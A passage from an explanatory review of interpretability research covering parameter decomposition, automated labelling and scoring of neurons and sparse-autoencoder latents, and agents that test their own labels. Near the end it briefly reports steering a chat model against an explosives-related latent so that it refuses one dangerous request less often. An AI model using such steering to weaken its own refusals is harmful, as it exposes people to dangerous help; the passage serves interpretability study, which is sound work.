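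The comparison was not quite fair, because VPD learns to match the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to match each layer's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also trained two versions of the transcoders to match the final output. In one version, each transcoder received the original model's activations as input. In the other, it received activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. They tested both versions with both kinds of input.

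| Method | Rise in loss with original inputs | Rise in loss with earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Transcoders can therefore beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but they do much worse under the others. This suggests that they partly learn to compensate for particular errors instead of computing what the MLP computes. VPD's stability is stronger evidence in its favour than its lead in the original comparison.

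The team also tested for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one general latent into several narrow ones. VPD used about the same number of subcomponents when allowed between half and four times the original number, whereas larger transcoders used more latents. The team also compared writing directions between small and large versions of each method. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in the large one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. The 2.7% is weaker evidence against splitting than the steady number of subcomponents used, because VPD's subcomponents often differ a good deal between runs, and one with no close match cannot have several.

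### Editing the model by hand

If subcomponents are real parts of the model's machinery, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not to ordinary colons. Without further training, they replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

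The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weight matrices. When trained on ten examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so the example shows that such edits are possible but not how often they would work.

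A later post from Goodfire, *Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, describes a more useful edit to the same model, intended to destroy its ability to predict German while preserving its English. Training a single number, the strength of one German-related subcomponent, achieved this with about four tokens of German text, compared with 32 for LoRA. The training objective protected only English, but this edit also left French and Spanish almost unchanged, while the LoRA edits often damaged them.

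The edit benefited from the German text that VPD had already processed. The best setting also reversed the subcomponent's sign instead of switching it off, which is outside the range of strengths that VPD trains for. The edit damaged the model's Italian as well, because the subcomponent also responds to Italian, although its automatically written label mentioned only German. The post does not compare the edit with steering along an SAE latent.

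### Size, cost and the question of ground truth

The most obvious objection is that a model with 67 million parameters is tiny. People had trained transcoders on commercial models before VPD appeared. Bushnaq and colleagues accept the objection and hope to scale VPD up with a better adversary and a better causal importance function.

Much of the difficulty is the amount of computation required. Going by the published sizes, the causal importance function has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. By a rough calculation, training this function alone took about twice as much computation as training the model. At that ratio, decomposing a leading commercial model would be infeasible.

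One response is to decompose only what is needed for a particular purpose. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, look for the components that process chosen inputs and leave everything else in one large catch-all component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the computation that decomposing the whole model had taken. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on how the model handled other inputs. The method suits someone who already knows which behaviour to look for, but it can't list everything in the model.

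*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) instead decomposes all 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, using a related method called ASPD. At about 124 million parameters, the model is still small, but researchers have studied it for years and already knew which attention heads help it work out who receives something in a sentence. ASPD found components within those heads and connections between them. Removing one pair of components from the weights substantially suppressed the attention pattern that earlier work had described. The paper acknowledges that some mechanisms may need a finer split.

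A deeper objection is that there may be no true set of parts to find. Parameter decomposition can recover the mechanisms of toy models built with known ones, but nobody knows the true mechanisms of a real language model to compare against. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for both reading and writing directions, where 1 would mean identical directions. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, but transcoders trained on the final output, as VPD is, did no better than VPD.

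The researchers reply that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and that being faithful to the network's computation matters more than getting the same parts every time. If so, VPD finds one of many usable sets of parts. But the case for VPD then depends heavily on faithfulness, and a longer adversarial search still breaks the decomposition.

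## Labelling a component from the text that activates it

Whichever components researchers choose, they still have to find out what each one does. An incomplete label can mislead them, as the one on Goodfire's German subcomponent could have done. Researchers usually produce labels in five steps:

1. They run the model on a large collection of text and record the component's activation on every token.
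2. They collect short passages in which the component is active, and hold some of them back.
3. They show the rest to an explainer, a language model that writes a label such as "words about deadlines".
4. They give the label to another language model, the scorer. It reads the held-back passages without the activations and predicts where the component is active.
5. They compare the predictions with the real activations.

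The scoring matters because a language model will write a plausible label for almost anything.

### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, Bills's team ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 passages and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most. They presented each passage as a list of tokens, each paired with the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10.

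In simulation scoring, the scorer reads a label and a new passage and predicts the component's activation on each token. Each prediction is the average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the scorer gives each one. If it gives 8 a probability of 75% and 4 a probability of 25%, the prediction is 7. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

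Here is an invented example with two candidate labels for the same neuron:

| | The | report | is | due | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Predicted from "deadlines" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Predicted from "dates and times" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The true activations average 3 and differ from that average by −3, −3, −2, 6 and 2. The predictions from "deadlines" also average 3 and differ from it by −3, −1, −3, 5 and 2. The products of these differences, taken token by token, sum to 52. The correlation is 52 / √(62 × 48) ≈ 0.95, where 62 and 48 are the sums of squared differences. "Dates and times" scores only 0.51, because the scorer using it predicts the peak on "Friday".

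In practice, each score pools tokens from many passages. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, points out that multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged, so a label can score well without indicating how strong the activations are. The choice of passages matters more, because neurons are seldom strongly active and a random sample of text may contain hardly any strong activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mixture of random passages and those that activate the neuron most strongly, and later researchers adopted this mixture as the standard.

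Most of GPT-4's labels predicted activations poorly. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, give the average score as 0.151, a correlation at which the predictions account for about 2% of the variation in the activations. Only one neuron in 300 reached 0.8, and OpenAI said that most of those neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better labels than GPT-4. Scores also fell steeply when OpenAI labelled the neurons of larger models, which was a bad sign for a method meant for the largest ones.

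The team also tried changing the component to fit the label. They started from a random direction in one layer, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to match the scorer's predictions, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. Any procedure that optimises the score will raise it, but the size of the gap suggests that the poor labels were partly due to the neurons themselves.

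### Four cheaper scores

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) soon gave researchers millions of latents to label, and simulation was too expensive at that scale. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million latents from GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. Its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with an open model, Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

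Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe the full pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded activations on 10 million tokens of web text. For each latent, they gave the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed underneath.

Paulo and colleagues saved money mainly in scoring the labels. A typical latent is active in less than 0.1% of the text, so the main thing to predict is whether it is active at all. They therefore treated each label as a yes-or-no test and scored it on both passages where the latent was active and passages where it was not.

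In *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and picks the ones that contain what the label describes. One of their latents is active on "buffer", but also on "buff" and "Buffy". The next table uses the label "a buffer, something that separates or protects", with invented passages and answers.

| Passage | Latent active? | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| a buffer zone between the two armies | yes | yes |
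| add the buffer to the solution | yes | yes |
| the last season of Buffy | yes | no |
| a gift for film buffs | yes | no |
| the train was late again | no | no |
| she ordered the soup | no | no |
| two goals in the second half | no | no |
| rain is likely by evening | no | no |

The scorer is right on six of the eight passages, an accuracy of 0.75, where guessing would average 0.5. Its precision is 1.0 because every passage it accepted was active, but its recall is only 0.5 because it missed half the active passages. The label therefore correctly describes some of the text that activates the component, but is too narrow to cover all of it.

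*Fuzzing* applies the same kind of test to single tokens. The scorer receives passages with some tokens marked and decides whether every marked token fits the label. This is easier than simulation because the scorer doesn't have to find the active tokens. One latent, labelled as responding to web links with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognise a marked link without being able to predict which parts of it would activate the latent.

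*Surprisal* scoring measures how much higher a passage's log-probability is under a language model when the passage follows the label than when it follows the phrase "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should produce a larger increase for active passages than for inactive ones. The score is the chance that the increase is larger for a random active passage than for a random inactive one, which is known as the AUROC. Suppose the label raises the log-probability of two active passages by 6 and 3, and changes that of two inactive passages by 4 and −1. The active passage has the larger increase in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75.

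*Embedding* scoring uses a small model to turn the label and the passages into vectors. It ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the label's, and the score is again the AUROC.

Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted the passages that activated the latents, and checked which scores agreed with the ratings. The costs below are their estimates for scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each, using Llama 3.1 70B for the first three methods.

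| Method | Cost | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

Simulation therefore costs at least five times as much as fuzzing and agrees slightly less with human judgments. Embedding is cheap enough to filter out bad labels in a first pass, but too crude to determine whether a label is right.

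Comparing two scores can show what is wrong with a label. A latent that is active on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax" was labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The label describes the right kind of word, but it doesn't help pick out the passages where the latent is active, because so many passages contain a linking verb. All of these tests use only the input text. Paulo and colleagues also proposed a score for a latent's effect on the output, which the next section covers.

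### Strong passages or a broad sample

Bills and colleagues showed the explainer only the passages that activated the component most strongly. These usually make the pattern easy to see, but they can obscure what the component does at lower activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this approach with sampling at random from all passages that activated the latent, and with sampling equally from each part of its activation range. They scored the labels on active passages from every tenth of that range.

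| Passages shown to the explainer | Median fuzzing | Median detection |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Labels written from a broad sample score slightly higher on average, but for some latents the strongest passages give a better label. For the "buffer" latent, the strongest passages gave the narrow label, which scored 0.74 on detection, while a broad sample gave a label that included "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.93. For a latent about food and leftovers, the broad sample led the explainer to write a vague label about prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 0.54. The strongest passages gave a label about food that scored 0.89.

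Labels from the strongest passages are better at rejecting inactive text and worse at recognising weak activations. The same pattern appears in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), where labels based on top passages had an average precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64. Scoring the labels on the strongest passages too would hide the low recall. This criticism applies to much of the early work, including the standard mixture of top and random passages.

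Recent studies tend to sample more widely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the explainer up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quarter of the activation range, then scores the label on passages from separate articles. Two models from different companies write the labels, and each tests the other's. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the scorer sorts documents into bands by how strongly it predicts they activate the latent, with one band for inactive documents. A label that fits only the documents that activate the latent most strongly should do badly on this test.

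A label's score also depends on which *inactive* passages it is tested against. If a latent is active on "buffer" only in chemistry, the label "the word buffer" is wrong, but it would score well against random inactive passages because almost none of them contain the word. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder inactive passages, in which another latent with a similar writing direction is active.

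Some latents can't be tested properly because the collection of text contains too little that activates them. When Paulo and colleagues split 10 million tokens of text into pieces of 256 tokens, 15% of the latents in one large SAE for Gemma 2 9B never activated. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, 5% never activated. A latent that needs a long context can therefore look dead. Even if it does activate, the explainer's 32-token passages would probably leave out the text that activates it.

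### Latents compared with neurons

Paulo and colleagues also used their scores to compare SAE latents with neurons. Almost every neuron has some activation on every token, so they counted a neuron as active only when its activation was among the highest on that token.

| Components | Median fuzzing | Median detection |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with randomly assigned labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Latents of an untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
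| Gemma 2 9B, 32 strongest neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 strongest neurons per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Labels for latents score much higher than labels for neurons, and larger SAEs score higher than smaller ones. The labels for Llama's neurons are barely better than random. This is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, though he studied a different model. The discrepancy may be partly because these scores measure whether the *texts* have something in common, and Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron would score badly on that. The result still shows that short labels based on activating text suit latents much better than neurons.

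Even for latents, a median of about 0.75 is only halfway between guessing and perfection. A better explainer may not help much. On a sample of 100 latents, a person's labels scored 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, almost the same as those from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Showing the explainer 60 passages instead of 40 didn't help, nor did asking it to reason step by step. The person did better on simulation, with 0.36 against 0.29 for Llama, so there was some room for more exact labels. Otherwise, the latents, the scorer or the short passages seem to limit the scores.

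### What a label costs

Writing a label now costs less than a tenth of a cent, going by EleutherAI's estimate of $1,300. At that price, labelling the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $30,000, whereas doing it by hand would take some 1,400 years of work. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million latents, which looks too low. At the price per token implied by their scoring costs, the 40 passages alone would cost about $440 per million latents.

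Checking the labels costs much more than generating them. Fuzzing and detection together cost about 1.3 cents per latent, or roughly $430,000 for all 34 million. A researcher with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between labelling every latent and labelling fewer so that they can check which labels are reliable.

Researchers now use stronger models and more elaborate tests, so prices have not simply fallen since then. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 to label transcoder latents and GPT-5 mini to evaluate the labels, for about 2.4 cents each. In Llama-3.2-1B, latents are active about 4,200 times on an average prompt, so labelling all of them could cost nearly $100 for one prompt. The paper therefore labels at most 100 per prompt, chosen for their influence on the output. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026),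 an agent that runs its own experiments costs 34 times as much as a single request to the same model, but still only 0.6 cents per latent with a small model.

### Explainers trained for the task

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, labelled all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 4.6 cents each, or $21,000 in total. Using models trained for the job, they generated many candidate labels for each neuron and kept the best.

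Candidate labels for the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, the explainer generated "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. Scoring so many candidates with a large model would have cost too much, so the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations directly. They then generated 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, trained GPT-4o-mini on the best ones, and used it to generate 25 candidates for every neuron in the model. The untrained explainer needed about 150 candidates to match the trained one's results with 50.

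Each neuron's positive and negative activations were labelled separately, because a gated neuron's activation can have either sign. One neuron is strongly negative on text about the American West Coast and strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". A single label for both would have had to be something like "coasts".

On 100 random neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for an expert who could revise each label after seeing its score. Choi and colleagues had trained the scorer on labels much like the ones it was judging, and they warn that a trained scorer could learn to use patterns in the labels that people would not understand. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, without this training, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The finding that the automatic labels score higher than the expert's is therefore fairly solid, but the 0.61 depends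 heavily on the scorer.

Even the 0.38 is higher than the 0.29 that Paulo and colleagues got for SAE latents with the same kind of scorer. This doesn't show that neurons are easier to label, because Choi and colleagues tested mostly on the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, while Paulo and colleagues used passages from the whole range of activations.

More recent explainers don't use the passages. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) feeds a latent's direction into a language model as though it were a word, and trains the model to reply with the label. The explainer starts as a copy of the model that the latent came from. On latents it had not seen in training, its labels had a simulation score of about 0.45, slightly above the 0.43 of existing labels of the kind it had learned from. The explainer had learned more than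 a lookup, since copying the label of the most similar latent in the training set scored only 0.34.

Li and colleagues argue that a model has privileged access to its own workings, so it can explain itself better than other models can explain it. Qwen3-8B scored 0.41 on the same latents, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.40. But the larger model reached 0.45 after the researchers trained a mapping between the two models' activations. Much of the advantage on latents therefore seems to come from sharing a coordinate system, which a different model can acquire.

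An explainer that learns from existing labels also learns their mistakes. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a check against the model itself. The explainer proposes several labels for a latent, another model writes texts to fit each label, and the researchers measure how strongly those texts activate the latent. They then train the explainer to prefer labels whose texts activate the latent more strongly. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, an existing label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development", but a text written to fit it produced no activation. The trained explainer's label named the programming language Dart, and a text written to fit that label activated the latent strongly.

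In one layer of that model, labels from the explainer that He and colleagues trained scored 46 out of 100 on a test of whether texts written from a label activate the latent. Labels by GPT-5 scored 39, labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40, and the default labels on a public website scored 21. This test is very close to what they trained the explainer to do. On a separate measure of how well the labels identify activating text, the explainer and GPT-5 both scored 77, and in another layer GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored slightly higher than the explainer.

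### Public collections and current scores

The website in that comparison was Neuronpedia, which hosts more than five terabytes of activations, labels and related data for open models. Visitors can look up a component to read its label and see the passages that activate it. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* labels use the method of Bills and colleagues, which Johnny Lin adapted for newer models. Paulo and colleagues have also released labels through the site. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that some of the models in the Gemma Scope 2 collection still lacked labels.

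Many researchers now depend on these labels. Li and colleagues trained their explainer on them, as did He and colleagues, and Li and colleagues also used them as the correct answers in one test. The default labels come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and they did much worse than labels by newer models in He and colleagues' comparison. Anyone who looks up a latent should therefore read the passages as well as the label.

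The next table gives recent scores for SAE latents. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for Pythia-160M, a small open model, averaged separately over four collections of text.

| Source | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | Llama 3.2 1B | detection 0.75, fuzzing 0.76 |
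| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | simulation 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Pythia-160M | detection 0.66 to 0.69, simulation 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Chen | GPT-2 small, labels from Neuronpedia | fuzzing 0.84 |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the models or the SAEs. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the collection of text, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the labels, and found that together these choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the SAE design for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but individual latents' scores varied more. On simulation and detection, the ten best latents in one draw were no more likely than by chance to be among the ten best in another.

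Detection was the most stable score, and fuzzing was the least. Fuzzing scores often changed when the researchers only reworded a label, even though fuzzing had agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' test. Chen's 0.84 warrants particular caution, because a rule that counted the marked tokens without using the label scored 0.97 on the same data.

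## Labelling a component by its effects and by experiment

A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the residual stream in texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Choi and colleagues had labelled this neuron from text that activates it, and Shone and Dunlap point out that the label omits the name John. An explainer looking for a topic the passages share can easily miss a name that the model is only about to write.

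Shone and Dunlap conclude that researchers should look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. For gated neurons, this requires checking the sign of the activation. The gate of the "John" neuron, for example, is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector. Reading the vector without reversing it would give the wrong words.

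*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL uses its neurons to process the concepts named in GPT-4's labels for them. Even the most confident labels had little or no causal support. This may be partly because one of the model's 307,200 neurons seldom has much effect by itself.

### Labels written from the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a component active mainly on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the component promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", though neither fact alone gives a good label.

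*VocabProj* and *TokenChange* are two ways of labelling a component by its effect on the output. *VocabProj* multiplies the component's writing direction by the unembedding, as the logit lens does, and shows the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. *TokenChange* runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, once normally and once with the component fixed at a high value. It averages the change in each token's score and shows the explainer the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest.

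The team compared these labels with ordinary ones on about 12,000 latents and neurons from four models, using two tests:

- **Input test.** A language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not. The label passes if the average peak activation is higher for the first five.
- **Output test.** The researchers amplify the component while the model continues prompts such as "I think", then do the same with two random components. A language model reads the three sets of texts and picks the one that matches the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

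Labels from activating text usually did better on the input test, and output-side labels did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. This is partly because each kind of label was tested on evidence similar to the evidence used to write it. The difference matters in practice because people often use labels from activating text to choose which component to steer.

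Combining all the evidence worked best overall. For Gemma 2, it raised the scores on both tests by 6 to 10 points over the best single method. Joining the separate labels together worked better than asking a language model to summarise them.

The output test has the same weakness as the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, because it also amplifies a component well beyond its usual range. VocabProj also inherits the logit lens's poor results in early layers. The J++ lens from Ayonrinde and Lindsey could help there, and it would take about as little compute to apply because it is still a single matrix at each layer.

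Labelling a component by its effect on the model's output doesn't require any text that activates the component. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used such labels to find inputs that activate supposedly dead latents in Gemma 2's SAEs, so at least some of those latents activate rarely rather than never.

### Scoring a label by intervention

The intervention score that Paulo and colleagues proposed also starts from steered text, but it does not ask a judge to choose between components. The model continues a prompt with the latent amplified and again without it. A second language model, the scorer, reads each continuation, and the researchers compute how probable it then finds the label. The score is the average of

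log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | ordinary text)

Suppose the scorer gives the label "war" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after ordinary text and 1 in 50 after steered text. The probability has risen 20-fold, so the score is ln 20, or about 3. A label unrelated to the latent's effect would score about 0.

Stronger steering changes the text more, which could make some latents look easier to explain than others. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared latents at the same Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's steered and unsteered predictions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did the same in their output test. The score identified some latents that had a recognisable effect on the output but that the tests based on activating text had missed.

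### Asking a model what a direction means

One can also steer a model and ask it directly what it notices, instead of collecting steered text for an explainer. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, did this with models that process both images and text. They gave the model a blank white image, added a latent's writing direction at every image position in one layer of the network's vision part, and asked the model what it saw. They used its answer as the label.

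Steering avoids the common mistake of labelling a latent by something that is merely present in the images that activate it most strongly. For one latent, the usual approach of describing those images gave "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering gave a label about thin, intertwining branches with berries. In the model InternVL3, the team inspected the 300 latents on which the two methods' scores differed most. The usual approach, with heatmaps showing where the latent was active, had described an animal instead of the background for 125 of them, and steering had done so for none. The rate among all latents is probably much lower, since the team inspected only the largest disagreements.

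Overall, though, steering labels were worse than labels from heatmaps. For Gemma 3, the researchers generated images from each label and tested whether they activated the latent more than a random image did. They did so about 68% of the time for steering labels, 79% for heatmap labels, and 84% for labels that combined the two methods. But for InternVL3, the combination still described an animal in 117 of the 300 cases, so adding steering to misleading images removed little of the error.

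Text models need training for a similar task. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, inserted SAE latents' writing directions into Gemma 3 27B and asked for labels. Without training, the model's answers agreed with existing labels for only 1–3% of latents. The insertion changes an activation h to

h′ = h + 0.2 × n × v

where v is the latent's writing direction scaled to length 1 and n is the average length of the activations at the tokens where the insertion happens. The inserted part is therefore always a fifth of the usual length. Meng and colleagues froze the layers up to that point and trained the later ones on up to 48,000 labels from Neuronpedia, after a language model had filtered out poor ones.

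The best version agreed with Neuronpedia on 52% of new latents that met the same quality standard as the training labels. It agreed on 81% of a stricter set of labels for latents near the start of the dictionary, which the Matryoshka loss encourages to be general. Training on only 1,500 labels gave 36% agreement on the first set. Agreement was lower in later layers, and the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, stayed below 20% on the first set. The trained 27B model also worked on a different SAE for the same layer without more training.

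The model can combine directions when it receives them together. Given one latent for exhaustion and one for deadlines, it output "deadlines and exhaustion", which suggests that it does more than retrieve a stored label for each direction.

However, the method learned from labels of what *activates* latents, and its score measures agreement with more labels of that kind. Its labels therefore do not describe a latent's effect, even though it reads the writing direction. If it had learned to label neurons perfectly by this standard, it would probably also leave out "John". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not establish correctness. In some examples they selected, their model's label was the better one. One latent's strongest token was always "forever", which was also the model's label, while Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states".

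### Agents that test their own labels

All these methods produce a label in one attempt. A researcher with an idea about a component would normally test it by writing one sentence that should activate the component if the idea is right and another that should not. Language-model agents can now run such tests too.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 four roles in *SAGE*. An explainer reads the ten passages that activate a latent most strongly and proposes four hypotheses. A designer writes text to test each one, an analyzer examines the activations, and a reviewer decides whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it, revise it or try another text. If several different hypotheses survive, the final label includes all of them. Liu and colleagues built NeuronScope, a multi-agent explainer specifically for polysemantic neurons.

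One latent in Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the label to "can't". The passages that activated the latent most strongly could not have revealed this mistake alone, because every "can't" also fits the broader label. In Gemma 2 2B, SAGE found that a latent for locks in computer code did not activate on the sentence "He turned the lock on the door."

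Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-shot method on ten components from each of four layers in each of three models, using GPT-5 for both methods. Averaged over the 12 layers, SAGE's labels scored 0.59, against 0.30 for Neuronpedia's, when used to write new text that activates the component, and 0.71 against 0.64 when used to predict activations on held-back text. The smaller gain, in prediction, is better evidence because refining a label with SAGE already involves almost the same task as the writing test. That gain is also fairly consistent, with SAGE ahead in 11 layers and level in the other.

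The InterpAgent system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* has two loops. FeatureExplainer refines labels, much as SAGE does. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not. It then ranks the competing labels on seven measures:

- detection, fuzzing and surprisal scores adapted from Paulo and colleagues
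- how close the label is to activating text in an embedding model
- a language model's rating of how well the label fits
- the statistical significance of the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts, and its size

The agent looks at the measures on which a label scored lowest, proposes revisions and tests again. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and flags the latent as polysemantic.

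The researchers compared one-shot labels with up to four revisions in Gemma 2 models. A revised label ranked first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures look impressive until one counts the competitors. With one original and four revisions, a revision would win 80% of the time even if revising made no difference. The results for layer 17 show how often each version ranked first:

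| Model | One-shot | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |

All five labels won about equally often for Claude and Gemini, but for GPT-4o mini the one-shot label won more often than any revision. So the win rates provide little evidence that revising helps.

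The ranking may be part of the problem. To compute its fuzzing score, InterpAgent marks random tokens in activating passages and has a language model judge whether the label accounts for them. The test includes no inactive passages, so a label vague enough to fit anything can get a perfect score.

The individual cases are more persuasive. For example, one latent's original label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but all four revised labels added that the text was in informal French.

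InterpAgent's other loop, FeatureFinder, starts with a topic and looks for components. It runs groups of prompts through the model, clusters them by their activations, and tests which latents are more active in one group than in the rest. It then corrects for the many comparisons, discards small differences, and has a language model screen the candidates, which leaves 0.2–4% of them. The remaining latents responded more to matching prompts than to random ones for five language families, code, mathematics and harmful content.

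In OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer, the same procedure found neurons that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had already identified by hand. This is a stronger test because their analysis did not depend on InterpAgent. The InterpAgent researchers also searched for a latent related to explosives and steered a chat model against its direction at 50 times the normal scale. The model became less likely to refuse one dangerous request but still refused an unrelated one. This suggests that the latent contributes to refusing the first request, though it is a single demonstration.

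### Predicting, simulating and triggering neurons

Tigges and colleagues also had agents run experiments and write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They then tested whether a language model, given a description, could predict when the neuron fires (is strongly active), imitate the neuron, and activate it.

Given only a neuron's description, the judge could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is easy to reject. The description "American states" might do nearly as well as "Colorado" for the Colorado neuron, because few random passages mention any state. Accuracy can also hide many false alarms if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. The judge finds 95 of the 100 passages but also wrongly accepts 495 others.

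The simulation test measures how useful the predicted activations are to the model. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if switching the neuron off raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that could be repaired, the simulation would repair about 0.058. This test is more informative than a correlation because it gives more weight to errors on tokens where the neuron matters more.

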